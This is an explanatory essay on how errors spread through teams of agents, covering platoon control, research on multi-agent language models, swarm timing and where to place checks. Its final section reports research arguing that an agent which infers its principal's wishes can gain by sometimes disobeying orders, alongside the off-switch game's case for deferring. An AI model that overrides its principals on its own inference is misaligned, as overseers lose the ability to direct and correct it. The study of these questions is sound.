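The lead car can broadcast its position instead of its speed, but then each follower has to know its place in the line, measure its distance from the leader accurately and use the same spacing as the other cars. When the leader sends only its speed, a car can join the back without knowing how many cars are ahead of it.

A speed report also goes out of date more slowly than a position report. At 25 metres per second, a position report half a second old is wrong by 12.5 metres, while a speed report of the same age is still right if the leader hasn't changed speed. Peters Rivas proves that a delayed position report can leave a lasting spacing error and that a delayed speed report doesn't, provided the designer chooses suitable settings. For the same reason, a standing goal probably stays valid longer than a status update.

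If the leader's radio can't reach the whole platoon, followers can relay its message. When each car forwards the original message with a short delay, suitable settings keep the errors in the gaps between cars bounded, except at one critical delay in the speed-based design. But the followers' errors relative to the leader can grow without limit as the platoon gets longer, so a long platoon can be safe from collisions and still stretch and bunch up as a whole.

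Passing on an estimate works less well. In another of his designs, each car estimates its position relative to the leader by adding its own gap error to the total it receives from the car ahead, then passes the new total back. Without delay, this is equivalent to broadcasting the leader's position. With any delay, the gap errors grow along the line, even with settings that keep them bounded in the other designs. The proof covers only vehicles with linear dynamics, but this design resembles forwarding a fresh summary of an order, while the earlier one resembles forwarding the order word for word.

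A follower that responded only to the leader would also be in danger. If the second car in a line of three braked suddenly, the third would keep matching the leader's speed and hit the second.

*Observer-based Control for Vehicle Platooning with a Leader of Varying Speed* (Jiang, Abolfazli and Charalambous, 2021) describes the need for the leader to reach every follower as a big barrier to large platoons. In its design, only the first few cars hear the leader. The others estimate their position relative to it from messages sent by several cars ahead. The drawback is that the cars have to keep a time gap, which takes up more road.

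### Wrong information for one agent or for all

*From Local Errors to System Failures* compares the same two cases in teams of language agents. The researchers put an error either in the input all the agents shared or in one agent's input. They tested three Qwen models on questions that require facts from several documents, with the agents organized in six ways, including a sequence, a vote, a debate and a hierarchy.

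Accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when the error was in the shared input, and by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it. The largest model was the most accurate without errors but still lost 21 to 33 points when the whole team received an error. The loss also depended on the team's layout. With the 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a mesh, where agents exchange messages widely, but only from 34% to 28% in a team that worked through rounds of feedback.

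Neither loss measures what happens when a wrong order passes down a relay, so the comparison is not evidence that a leader should relay her orders. When one agent received the error, its teammates still had the correct input. If a leader gives a wrong figure to the first agent in a strict relay, nobody further down has the right one. The smaller loss shows what happens when one agent garbles a correct broadcast, like the single car that misheard the leader's speed, and the larger loss shows what happens when the broadcast is wrong.

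### Predicting the spread from single agents

The same researchers tried to use measurements of individual agents to predict how an error would affect the whole team. Their model, REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), starts from paired runs, in which a team answers the same question twice under the same conditions, once normally and once with an error added. Another language model compares the two runs and scores how much each agent's input and output changed, from 0 to 1. It gives separate scores for wrong facts, invented material, unfaithfulness to sources and irrelevance.

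REPA then describes each agent with two matrices, or grids of numbers:

*x*(in) = *A* × *f*

*x*(out) = *M* × *x*(in)

Here *f* lists the changes that reach the agent from the task and from other agents, and *A* estimates how these changes combine in the agent's input. *M* is a more detailed version of a follower's gain, with one row and one column for each of the four kinds of error. One entry, for example, estimates how much invented material appears in the output for each unit of factual error in the input.

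To predict the effect on the final answer, REPA multiplies the matrices along each route the error can take and adds the products. As a simplified example, suppose there is only one kind of error, and three agents work in sequence, each passing on half of any error in its input. The first agent reads only the task. For the other two, the error in the input is 0.6 times the error in the task plus 0.4 times the error in the previous agent's message.

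An error of size 1 that reaches only the first agent leaves it at size 0.5. The second agent passes on 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.1, and the third passes on 0.02. If all three agents read the error in the task, it reaches the final answer by three routes:

| Route to the final answer | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Task → third agent | 0.30 |
| Task → second agent → third agent | 0.06 |
| Task → first agent → second agent → third agent | 0.02 |
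| Total | 0.38 |

An error sent to every agent has 19 times the effect of one relayed down the chain, mostly because the last agent reads it directly. Adding more agents hardly reduces the total effect, which levels off at 0.375 as the chain grows.

The researchers fitted the matrices on one set of questions and tested them on another. They ranked the test conditions by how strongly the error affected the result and compared this ranking with REPA's. The correlation was 0.83 to 0.85 across the three models, where 1 would be a perfect match. Using a single gain for the whole team gave a correlation of only 0.04 to 0.27, so one number per team evidently leaves out too much.

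REPA was much less successful at predicting the size of the effect. Its mean absolute error was 0.22 to 0.24 on the four scores, compared with 0.27 to 0.29 for the single gain. In a test across ten subjects, REPA again predicted rank better than size. For questions about photosynthesis, the rank correlation was 0.82 but the mean error was 0.39. A leader could use REPA to decide which of two layouts is more vulnerable, but not to estimate how much damage a particular mistake will do.

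A linear model can't capture some of the ways agents handle text. It assumes that doubling the error in the input doubles the change in the output, but an agent may reject an absurd figure and accept a plausible one. REPA also allows no negative numbers in its matrices, so errors that arrive by two routes always add up. It can't represent an agent that notices a conflict between two messages and drops both claims. The researchers note that their equations don't imply that text generation is linear.

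The scores measure only how much the text changed, not whether the answer became wrong. In the prediction tests, the scoring model's input also included information about the planted error, with an instruction not to treat it as evidence, so the scoring wasn't fully blind.

Correct information may not have to reach every agent. In another test, the researchers gave retrieved evidence either to every agent or to one agent that REPA had selected. Giving it to one agent used 55% to 60% as many tokens as giving it to all of them. Accuracy was 4 points higher with the largest model, but 2 points lower with the smallest and lower still with the 14-billion-parameter model.

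### Why a vote can't remove a shared mistake

Agents who all receive the same false message might still reach the right answer by voting, if enough of them recognize that it's false. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) gives a simple model of when this fails. Nine agents vote on a yes-or-no question. They normally make mistakes independently, but sometimes a shared failure makes them all more likely to be wrong.

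Suppose each of the nine agents is wrong 10% of the time in normal conditions. A majority of them will be wrong in 0.09% of cases. If the agents instead vote in three groups of three and the groups then vote, the figure is 0.23%. Now suppose the leader's order contains a false premise 5% of the time, and each agent is then wrong 90% of the time. The error rates rise to 5.1% for the single vote and 5.2% for the groups. The layout now hardly matters, because almost all the errors come from the leader.

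Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, prove that in a model with shared errors, majority voting can't push the error rate below a fixed floor, however many members vote. They tested a version of the model on 174,384 votes from 28 language models. Allowing for shared errors raised the *R*² of their predictions of committee losses from 0.840 to 0.967.

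Language models share many errors even without a misleading order. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but voting could not identify which one.

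Using a variety of models only partly reduces shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, but so do more accurate models. In a study based on the card game Hanabi, *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) found that copies of one model failed together far more often than chance would predict. Most of this excess came from situations that were hard for every model, so mixing models didn't remove it.

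Measuring how often pairs of models fail together can also underestimate how often all of them do. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. There were 17 problems that all the models failed, about two and a half times as many as the correlations between pairs had predicted.

Agents that rely on the same source are the closest case to agents given a false premise by their leader. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) had three models decide how real events had turned out. Each was right about 82% of the time, so a vote would have been right about 91% of the time if their errors had been independent. The vote was less accurate than that because the models tended to be wrong on the same questions, with error correlations of 0.53 to 0.69. This typically happened when the retrieved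 evidence was ambiguous, incomplete or misleading.

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) offers a rough way to calculate the loss, treating a correlation of 0.6 as a 60% chance that all the agents are right or wrong together. With three models that are each 82% accurate, the vote would then be right about 86% of the time, so shared errors would remove more than half of the expected gain.

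### The figure of 17.2

Discussions of agent layouts often cite a finding from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) that errors grow 17.2 times in teams without a coordinator and 4.4 times in teams with one. These figures don't mean that teams without a coordinator made about four times as many mistakes.

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of models, layouts and benchmarks. In the independent layout, the agents worked separately and the system simply joined their outputs. In the centralized layout, an orchestrator assigned the work and checked the results. In the decentralized layout, the agents debated one another. The hybrid layout had an orchestrator and some direct exchange between agents.

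The 17.2 is an estimate of extra work caused by failures of coordination, which the researchers derived from the tokens in the agents' records. It isn't a multiple of total work either, since independent teams took only 58% more turns than a single agent. The 2026 revision of the paper separates this measure from the team's task error rate divided by the single agent's, which it puts at about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates give slightly lower ratios:

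| Layout | Amplification in token records | Average success rate | Error rate relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralized | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Centralized | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

On average, independent teams failed 18% more often than a single agent, while the other three layouts did about as well as a single agent. The amplification measure didn't significantly predict success once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams.

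The task mattered much more than the averages suggest. Centralized teams scored 81% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents could research different parts of a question at the same time. They scored 50% lower on a planning task set in the game Minecraft, where each step depended on the one before. Independent teams scored 70% lower than a single agent on that task.

An orchestrator seemed to help agents keep track of information. Agents failed to use something already established in 8.3% of cases in centralized teams and 24.1% in independent ones. This is relevant to a leader who worries that her constraints will get lost. But the study looked at agents' mistakes under correct instructions, so it can't show what an orchestrator does with a wrong order. It also used models that are now more than a year old, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

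### Teams with one faulty member

For *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent in a team unreliable, either by rewriting its role so that it introduced subtle errors or by altering its messages. Performance fell by 23.7% in linear teams, where messages went one way down a chain. It fell by 10.5% in flat teams, where the agents talked to one another as equals, and by 5.5% in hierarchies.

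The researchers attribute the hierarchies' advantage to a higher-level agent that sees several answers to the same problem. In one of these teams, two agents debated and a judge chose between them, so the judge could compare a bad argument from one debater with a good one from the other. In a chain, there is no second answer to compare with the first.

The faulty agent was always a worker, such as a coder or a debater, and never the judge, so the result is evidence that a hierarchy protects against a bad follower, but not against a bad leader. When Xie and colleagues planted a notice at the hub, it spread to every agent, but when they planted it at a worker, it reached few. This suggests that the same layout can be weak against the leader's errors.

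The comparison between layouts is also less reliable than the percentages make it look. Only two systems represented each layout, and one linear and one flat system handled only programming. Programming was the most fragile task, with a loss of 22.6%, compared with 4.7% for translation, so the tasks may explain part of the difference between layouts.

In the programming tests, code that ran but didn't do what the task required caused more damage than code with obvious faults. Putting errors in a larger share of the messages also did more harm than putting more errors in each message. A leader's wrong goal has both features, since it produces work that looks sound and it can affect every agent's work.

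### Matching the route to the mistake

Broadcasting works best for information that only the leader has and that could be lost or distorted in a handoff, such as a budget, a deadline or a ban on changing the live database. If each handoff in a relay preserves a constraint 95% of the time, only about 60% of orders will still contain it after ten handoffs. Sending the original order along with each handoff prevents this loss and still lets agents build on one another's work, much as the cars use both the radio and the car ahead. In Barrak's pipelines, later agents could correct the planner because they had the original question. If the leader forgot to mention a constraint, neither a broadcast nor a relay will supply it.

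The strongest reason not to broadcast everything is that the leader's message may contain a false premise. If the leader in the aircraft-manufacturer example sends her cost figure to the whole team, all the agents can start using it at once. She could instead broadcast the question and ask one agent to take the figure from the company filing and pass it on. That agent might make a mistake, but the others could check its figure against the filing without contradicting their leader.

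If she does send the figure to every agent, she shouldn't settle disagreements by majority vote. If five agents repeat her number and a sixth quotes the filing, only the sixth has given her new evidence.

Broadcasting an order to every agent can reveal that it is ambiguous. Suppose 30% of agents would read an order to archive old customer records one way and 70% the other. If six agents read it independently and each states its plan, there is an 88% chance that at least two will disagree. That chance is lower if the agents are copies of one model. In a relay, the first agent picks a meaning and the others may never see the original wording.

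A correction should usually go to everyone who received the original order, because an agent that misses it will keep working from the old version. If a correction has to pass through ten agents that each take 20 minutes to forward it, it will reach the eleventh more than three hours late.

When the goal is wrong, agents may have nothing to check it against, whether it was relayed or broadcast. The main difference is how much work they do before the leader notices. A broadcast starts them all on the wrong goal at once, but in a relay where each agent waits for the one before it, the leader can look at the first agent's work before the second begins.

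## Where should checks go, and can a correction come too late?

A leader can check the first agent's work before the second begins. A check like this, on a message between one agent and the next, is called a gate. Checking only the final report, after every agent has finished, would take less of her time. Singh and Pawar, whose illustration is the basis for the aircraft-manufacturer example, compared these two choices in a pipeline that answered questions about company accounts.

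The pipeline passed work through the same researcher, analyst, writer and reviewer agents in turn as in that example. As soon as the researcher finished, Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures across 140 questions. They moved dollar amounts and other large numbers up or down by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

### How a number becomes hard to check

Two checkers then looked for the altered figures in each agent's output. One was the model GPT-4o, which audited the output without reference answers. The other was a simple program that compared numbers with reference values.

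| Output checked | Flagged by the model | Flagged by the program | Flagged by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Detection fell most when the analyst turned raw numbers into calculations. Anyone with the filing can look up a cost of $71.2 billion, but no filing contains the 8.3% rise that the analyst calculated from it. To check the rise, you have to find the two figures behind it and redo the calculation, because many pairs of figures give the same percentage. Once the writer has produced a sentence about cost pressures and supply chains, there may be no number left to check. The reviewer changed little, so detection hardly fell at the last step.

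Some of the decline probably occurs simply because the writer leaves out some of the altered figures, and a checker can't flag a figure that isn't there. In a second pipeline with no checks, 92.2% of the altered figures were still in the analyst's text but only 65.9% were in the writer's. A conclusion based on an omitted figure may still remain in the text.

Better models were better auditors, but even Qwen3.5, the best of four other models, flagged only 87.0% of the altered figures in the researcher's output. All four found altered percentages more often than altered dollar amounts, because a percentage that is ten points off often looks absurd, while a large company's costs could plausibly be 15% higher. Newer models may do better, but no model can determine which of two plausible figures is right without the filing.

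### A gate at every handoff

Singh and Pawar ran the second pipeline three ways: with no checks, with a check after the last agent, and with a gate at every handoff. All the checks were programs that matched numbers.

| | No checks | Check at the end | Gate at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered figures that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports with no altered figures | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
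| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method. But the end check could only detect errors, while the gates told the next agent which value to use instead. The 2.3-point difference between the first two columns is probably chance, since the end check couldn't change the report. A fairer test would let the end check send the report back for a rewrite. This would probably remove many more errors, but it would take longer. If each agent works for 20 minutes, redoing the first agent's work takes 20 minutes and redoing the whole chain takes 80.

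The quality scores have the same problem. The gates seem to lower the score by half a point compared with the end check. But the end check scored 0.28 higher than no checks, even though it couldn't change anything, so the scores evidently vary by about that much from run to run. The scores also measured only consistency, so a fluent report built on a false figure could do well. The gates did cause some damage. In 87 of the 266 cases where they caught an altered figure, the next agent dropped the wrong value without using the right one, which left a gap in the analysis.

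### Three gates that worked like one

To predict how many errors survive, Singh and Pawar multiply the shares that escape each gate. The three gates flagged 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the altered figures, so the formula gives

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106

or 10.6%. The measured survival was 16.2%, and they put the difference down to rounding and changes of format.

The multiplication only works if the second gate is as likely to catch a figure the first gate missed as any other figure. The first gate missed 85 figures. At a catch rate of 51.7%, the second should have caught about 44 of them, but the second and third together caught only five. In total, the three gates caught 76.9% of the altered figures, barely more than the first gate alone. Independent gates would have caught 89.4%. All three used the same matching method, so a number in a format the first gate couldn't match would probably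 get past the others too. For much the same reason, agents that share a mistake can't correct one another by voting.

The third gate's 10.7% understates how well late checks work, because only 24.6% of the altered figures were still in the text when it reached that gate. Singh and Pawar take the 10.7% to mean that nearly 90% of errors are beyond recovery once they are part of a narrative, but the gate couldn't have flagged more than 24.6%. As a share of the altered figures still present, the three gates flagged roughly 78%, 74% and 43%. In the first pipeline, where no gate had removed anything, the matching program flagged 65.0% of the altered figures in the writer's text.

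The first handoff is still the best place for a single gate, because the numbers are in their simplest form and no other agent has used them yet. A second gate should use a different kind of check, such as recalculating the analyst's ratios from the filing instead of matching numbers again. In branching pipelines, Singh and Pawar recommend gates wherever parallel results merge and before anything goes into a memory that later agents will read. Another promising option, which they didn't test, is to pass each figure along in a labelled field with its source, so that the writer's sentence still comes with the number behind it.

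### What should a gate compare with?

These gates worked because they had reference values. If a gate compared each message with the leader's brief instead of the company filing, it would restore any false figure in the brief that an agent had corrected. For example, if an agent looked up the filing and wrote $63.1 billion, the gate would change it back to the brief's $71.2 billion.

A leader's error exists before the first agent starts, so the equivalent of Singh and Pawar's first gate is a check on the brief. This check could catch a missing constraint by comparing the brief with a standing rule, such as a spending limit that applies to every order.

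A wrong goal is harder to catch, because a check may have only the order itself to go by. A manager who asks for as many code changes as possible, when she wants reliable software, could write down why she wants the changes before the work begins, so that a reviewer can compare the order with her reason. She could also notice the problem from the number of changes her team has to undo, but only after the changes have been in use for a while, so her correction would come late.

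### Correcting an error that has already gone

A late correction leaves more to undo, as Xie and colleagues found when they intervened at different steps. It can also be wrong by the time it arrives, because the team may have changed course since the leader last looked.

Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studies this with a mathematical model. The agents move towards one another's views while a verifier pushes them towards the truth, but the verifier needs time to read and look things up, so it reacts to what the agents thought some rounds ago. In the model, the team's error is a mixture of patterns that fade at different speeds. The slowest pattern sets the limit on how hard the verifier can push. In the extreme case where this pattern wouldn't fade at all without the verifier, its size *x* follows the rule

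*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) − β × *x*(*t* − *d*)

Here *t* counts rounds, *d* is the delay, and β is the share of the old error that the verifier subtracts in each round.

Suppose a team overestimates the cost of a project by $10 million. The verifier reads estimates that are two rounds old and tells the team to subtract the full error, so β is 1. The first correction makes the estimate exactly right. But the next two corrections are also based on estimates from before the fix, so the team subtracts $10 million twice more and ends up $20 million too low. In round 4 the verifier reads the correct estimate from round 1 and changes nothing. After that it reads estimates that are too low and tells the team to raise the estimate, again for too long.

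| Round | Error with β = 1 | Error with β = 0.3 | Error with β = 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 7 | 8.6 |
| 2 | −10 | 4 | 7.2 |
| 3 | −20 | 1 | 5.8 |
| 4 | −20 | −1.1 | 4.6 |
| 5 | −10 | −2.3 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 10 | −2.6 | 2.8 |
| 7 | 30 | −2.3 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 40 | −1.6 | 1.6 |

By round 8 the estimate in the first column is $40 million too high, four times the original error, even though the verifier measured every error correctly. With β at 0.3 the estimate overshoots a little and then settles, and with β at 0.14 it falls toward the right value without overshooting.

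For the error to die out, β must stay below

2 sin(π/(4*d* + 2))

This limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one round, 0.62 with two and 0.28 with five. For a longer delay of *d* rounds, it is close to 1.57/(*d* + 0.5), so doubling the delay roughly halves the correction the team can safely take. Similarly, in a vehicle platoon, a slower actuator means each follower must react more gently. If messages between agents are delayed by the same number of rounds, the agents' pull on one another also counts towards the limit.

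Gentle correction leaves a lasting error if the source of the error is still active. Suppose the agents reread a false figure in the leader's brief every round, and each reading raises their estimate by $1 million. The error settles where the correction cancels this push, at 1/β million dollars. With a delay of five rounds, β has to stay below 0.28, so the team's estimate ends up at least $3.5 million too high. Correcting the brief would remove the push.

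### Does this happen with language models?

Itkin tested whether language models would carry out a delayed correction of this kind. Agents built on six different models estimated eight numerical quantities. A program with access to the right answers calculated the corrections from either the agents' current error or their error five rounds earlier, and the prompt included an instruction to follow them. β was 0.5, which is below the limit for no delay and above the limit for a five-round delay. Depending on the model, the estimates swung from one side of the truth to the other in 0% to 4% of runs without the delay and in 58% to 100% of runs with it.

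This result shows that agents can pass on a badly timed correction, but the program made them follow the model's rule, so it doesn't show that a verifier checking facts would follow that rule.

In September 2026, Itkin ran a larger test that was closer to ordinary fact-checking. Three agents discussed each of 400 questions with four others that always gave wrong answers. A verifier commented on either the latest answers or those from five rounds earlier. Itkin couldn't tell whether the delay made factual errors fluctuate more or less, mainly because the agents so often declined to answer. The share of correct answers was 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points higher with the delay, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Itkin says that neither study establishes the instability for ordinary fact-checking.

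Factual corrections should cause less trouble because they usually give the right value, so repeating them does no harm. If the leader writes "the figure is $63.1 billion" three times, the agents will still have $63.1 billion. If she writes "lower the figure by $8.1 billion" three times and they obey each time, they will end up with $46.9 billion. Itkin's rule describes this second kind of correction, which leaders give whenever they ask for a change of degree, such as a shorter report or a more cautious tone. If a leader asks for a shorter report, receives a draft that her agents wrote before they read her message, and asks again, the next version may be far too short.

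### Waiting for a swarm to settle

The verifier in the cost example did harm by acting again before its first correction had shown up in what it read. Researchers have found a related problem with new orders in robot swarms, which are large groups of simple robots that coordinate with their neighbours. A swarm can do better if its operator waits a while before giving the next command, an effect called neglect benevolence. The idea of neglect time is based on the opposite assumption, that a machine does worse the longer its operator ignores it.

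*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) formally defines the idea and shows how to calculate the best time to give an order. As summarized in *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (Sycara, 2016), a system shows neglect benevolence if it has any state in which applying the operator's input would lower its performance. The researchers proved that every stable system with fixed linear rules has this property.

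Waiting to give a new order can save time. Suppose a robot covers 10% of the remaining distance to its goal every second. It starts at 0 and heads for 100, but the operator now wants it at 50. If she gives the new order immediately, the robot slows down because its goal is closer, and it takes 38 seconds to get within 1 unit of 50. If she waits 7 seconds, the robot reaches 52 at its faster pace and then needs only 8 more seconds to get that close to 50, for a total of 15. But if the new goal were at −50, every second of waiting would take the robot further away. The proof therefore shows only that there are always some situations in which waiting saves time.

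In one of Sycara's examples, a swarm is moving into one formation when the operator wants another. The best time to give the new order is 20.6 seconds in, and 10 seconds is too early. In another example, an immediate order splits the swarm and only four robots reach the goal, but with a delayed order they all do. Sometimes the swarm can meet a deadline only if the operator waits. Timing can matter even when the orders stay the same, and a summary of Nagavalli's doctoral research from Carnegie Mellon University reports that changing only the timing of some robots' updates can shift the value the whole swarm agrees on.

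### Can people find the right moment?

In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) asked 21 people to steer 40 simulated robots towards hidden targets. When the operator ordered a new direction, each robot's direction was off by a random amount. The robots then repeatedly averaged their direction with their neighbours' until they all headed the same way. Every new order brought the errors back, so an operator who gave orders too often kept the swarm from settling on one direction.

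Each person did the task with no delay, with a delay of 10 seconds each way, and with the same delay plus a display that predicted where the robots would be.

| | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.86 | 16.71 | 18.86 |
| Direction orders given | 27.81 | 17.76 | 18.86 |
| Connectedness of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

With a delay, people gave about a third fewer orders and the swarm held together better, which fits neglect benevolence. But they also found fewer targets. The delay both made people wait and showed them the robots' positions 10 seconds late, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The display made up for most of the loss, so a leader who has to work with old information may do better with a forecast of what her agents will have done by the time her order arrives.

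In a later experiment, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, asked people to choose when to switch a swarm from one formation to another. People learned to come close to the best moment, and displays that showed the swarm's progress towards agreement could help them. Li, Nam and colleagues, in *Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms*, add that people in that experiment almost always acted too early. They also gave operators a program that could choose the best sequence of behaviours for a swarm. Operators who had it used it for only about a quarter of their sequences, and on average their robots' routes were not significantly shorter.

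Language agents may not benefit from waiting in the same way. Walker and colleagues' robots became more accurate when left alone because averaging cancelled out their individual errors. A team of agents working from a false premise has no such process, and the longer its leader waits, the more work the agents will build on the mistake.

### How much influence should a leader have?

A leader can also intervene gently, with an order that the group may partly ignore. Sycara compared two kinds of leader. When a swarm copied the signal of a leader it recognised, it reached agreement in 20 steps. When the leader only influenced its neighbours, as any other robot would, agreement took 4,000 steps, but the swarm coped better with errors.

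Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall, in *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, studied what happens when the leader may be wrong. Their simulated robots searched for the best of several sites, much as honeybees choose a nest, and an operator could place beacons to attract them. In the first tests, the operator was a program that kept pushing the swarm towards one site whatever the robots reported. With strong beacons, it could make the swarm choose any site, however bad. With weak beacons, the swarm chose the best site more often despite the bad advice. When traps unknown to the operator surrounded the best site, the swarm lost at least 80% of its robots with strong beacons and no more than 21% with weak ones.

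The results were very different when 36 people replaced the program. This time, more influence meant placing up to eight beacons at once instead of one. The table shows how often the swarm chose the best site.

| Information given to the operator | Eight beacons | One beacon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Best site missing from the map | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Site quality mislabelled | 11 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

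People with bad information did better with more influence. Ashcraft and colleagues observed that people with eight beacons explored more and were more likely to check the map's information, which the stubborn program never did. When the information was correct, the extra beacons hurt performance. In four of the 12 runs the swarm failed to settle on any site in time, and constant input from the operator was one of the main causes of such failures. With only 12 runs in each condition, the exact figures are uncertain, but the best amount of influence clearly depended on how good the information was.

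They had also written software to limit the operator's influence automatically. It beat both alternatives in tests with simulated operators but came last with real people, succeeding in 18 of 36 runs. This is a good reason to be careful with tests of agent teams in which a program plays the leader.

### Which corrections can wait?

The leader should correct a false figure immediately, because every further step makes it harder to find and its effect will not fade on its own. She should give her agents the right value and ask them to redo anything that depended on the old one.

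A leader needs more patience with changes of degree, such as getting her agents to spend less. If she can't see the effect for two rounds, she can ask for a small cut each round, or ask for the whole cut once and wait. Asking for the whole cut every round made the cost estimate swing out of control.

When the goal changes, the right time to redirect the agents depends on what they are doing. Suppose a coding agent is halfway through moving customer records to a new database when its leader decides the next job is more urgent. Switching immediately could leave the records split between the two databases, so it is probably better to let the agent finish. But if she realizes the agent is about to delete the wrong records, she should stop it at once. She can work out the new order afterward, because a stopped agent can usually wait.

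## When should an agent question its instructions?

An agent that always does what it is told will carry out its leader's mistakes, while one that corrects its leader may stop some of them but will sometimes change an order that was right. Both effects of correcting the leader grow in a long chain. Suppose ten agents handle an order in turn, and each independently overrides 20% of wrong orders and 5% of right ones. Together they would change 89% of the wrong orders, but also 40% of the right ones. If 950 of the leader's 1,000 orders are right, the agents will change about 45 wrong orders and 380 right ones.

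### A robot that learns from its orders

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study this conflict with a mathematical model. A person knows what she wants and the robot doesn't, but both gain when she gets it. At each step she orders an action, and the robot chooses whether to carry it out. The person is "noisily rational", which means that she usually orders the best action but sometimes slips, and makes costly slips less often than trivial ones. The probability that she orders action *a* is proportional to

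exp(*Q*(*a*)/β)

where *Q*(*a*) is the action's value to her and β sets how erratic she is. If β is close to zero, she nearly always orders the best action. If it is very large, she orders at random.

A robot that always obeys can never do better than its orders. Another kind of robot uses all of a person's orders so far to estimate what she wants, then picks the action that best fits. Milli and colleagues prove that the best robot of this kind never does worse on average than an obedient one, and does better unless the person is perfectly rational. It can only do better by sometimes disobeying.

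Suppose a leader asks an agent for a report every day, in either a short or a long version. The short one is worth 2.2 points more to her, and β is 2. She therefore orders the short one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2.2/2)), or 75%, so an obedient agent sends the right version on 75% of days.

The leader is three times as likely to order the better version as the worse one, so an agent that starts with no idea which is better can treat each order as evidence. After three orders for the short version and one for the long, the odds are 3 × 3 × 3 ÷ 3, or 9 to 1, in favour of the short one. The agent should send the short version even on the day she asks for the long one. If it follows the majority of her orders, it picks the better version 84% of the time after three orders and 97% after eleven.

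Milli and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations with ten possible actions. As the robot received more orders, its advantage over blind obedience grew and it obeyed less often, until it followed only correct orders. When the person was more erratic, the robot's eventual advantage was larger, but it learned from her more slowly.

### When the robot has the wrong model of the person

The agent in the example assumes that the same version is better every day. Suppose the long report is better on the 30% of days when the board meets, and the agent knows nothing about the board. The leader still orders the right version 75% of the time, so 60% of her orders are for the short one. The agent concludes that she always wants the short version and treats her other orders as mistakes. It then sends the right version on only 70% of days, so she would be better off with an obedient agent, which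 would send it on 75%.

Milli and colleagues call this a missing feature. In their simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient and still did better than one that always obeyed. A designer who is unsure what people care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few. A wrong estimate of β can do less harm. For example, a robot that picks whichever preferences make the past orders most likely will take the same actions whatever β it assumes.

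A robot that learns what a person wants from her orders should nearly always agree with the first one, because it has no other evidence about her. Frequent disagreement at that stage suggests that the robot's model is missing something. In the simulations, a robot using this test obeyed the first ten orders and checked whether it could make sense of each one taken alone. If it often couldn't, it kept obeying. This robot did better than a learner without the check when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

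A noisily rational person's slips vary from one order to the next, so they average out. The leader in the aircraft-manufacturer example believes her wrong figure and would give it every time, so an agent that learned only from her orders would become increasingly certain of it. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people aren't really noisily rational, and point to research that models people with false beliefs. To catch this kind of mistake, the agent needs evidence from another source, such as the company filing.

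### The value of letting a person decide

A robot that doubts an action can leave the decision to a person. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyze a robot with three choices. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person either allows it or switches the robot off. The action is worth *U* to the person, which may be negative, and switching off is worth zero. The robot is unsure of *U*. Its gain from waiting, compared with its better alternative, is

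Δ = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

where π(*U*) is the probability that the person allows an action worth *U*, and E is the average over the robot's beliefs. If the person is rational, she allows only actions that help her, so waiting keeps the good outcomes and removes the bad ones. The robot then never loses by waiting, and gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

Suppose an agent believes its plan has a 60% chance of gaining 10 points and a 40% chance of losing 10. Acting immediately is worth 2 points on average. If the leader always judges plans correctly, asking her is worth 6. If she misjudges 20% of plans, asking is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 10, or 4 points, still better than acting immediately. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, an agent that favours its plan should ask whenever the leader is less likely to be wrong than the agent is.

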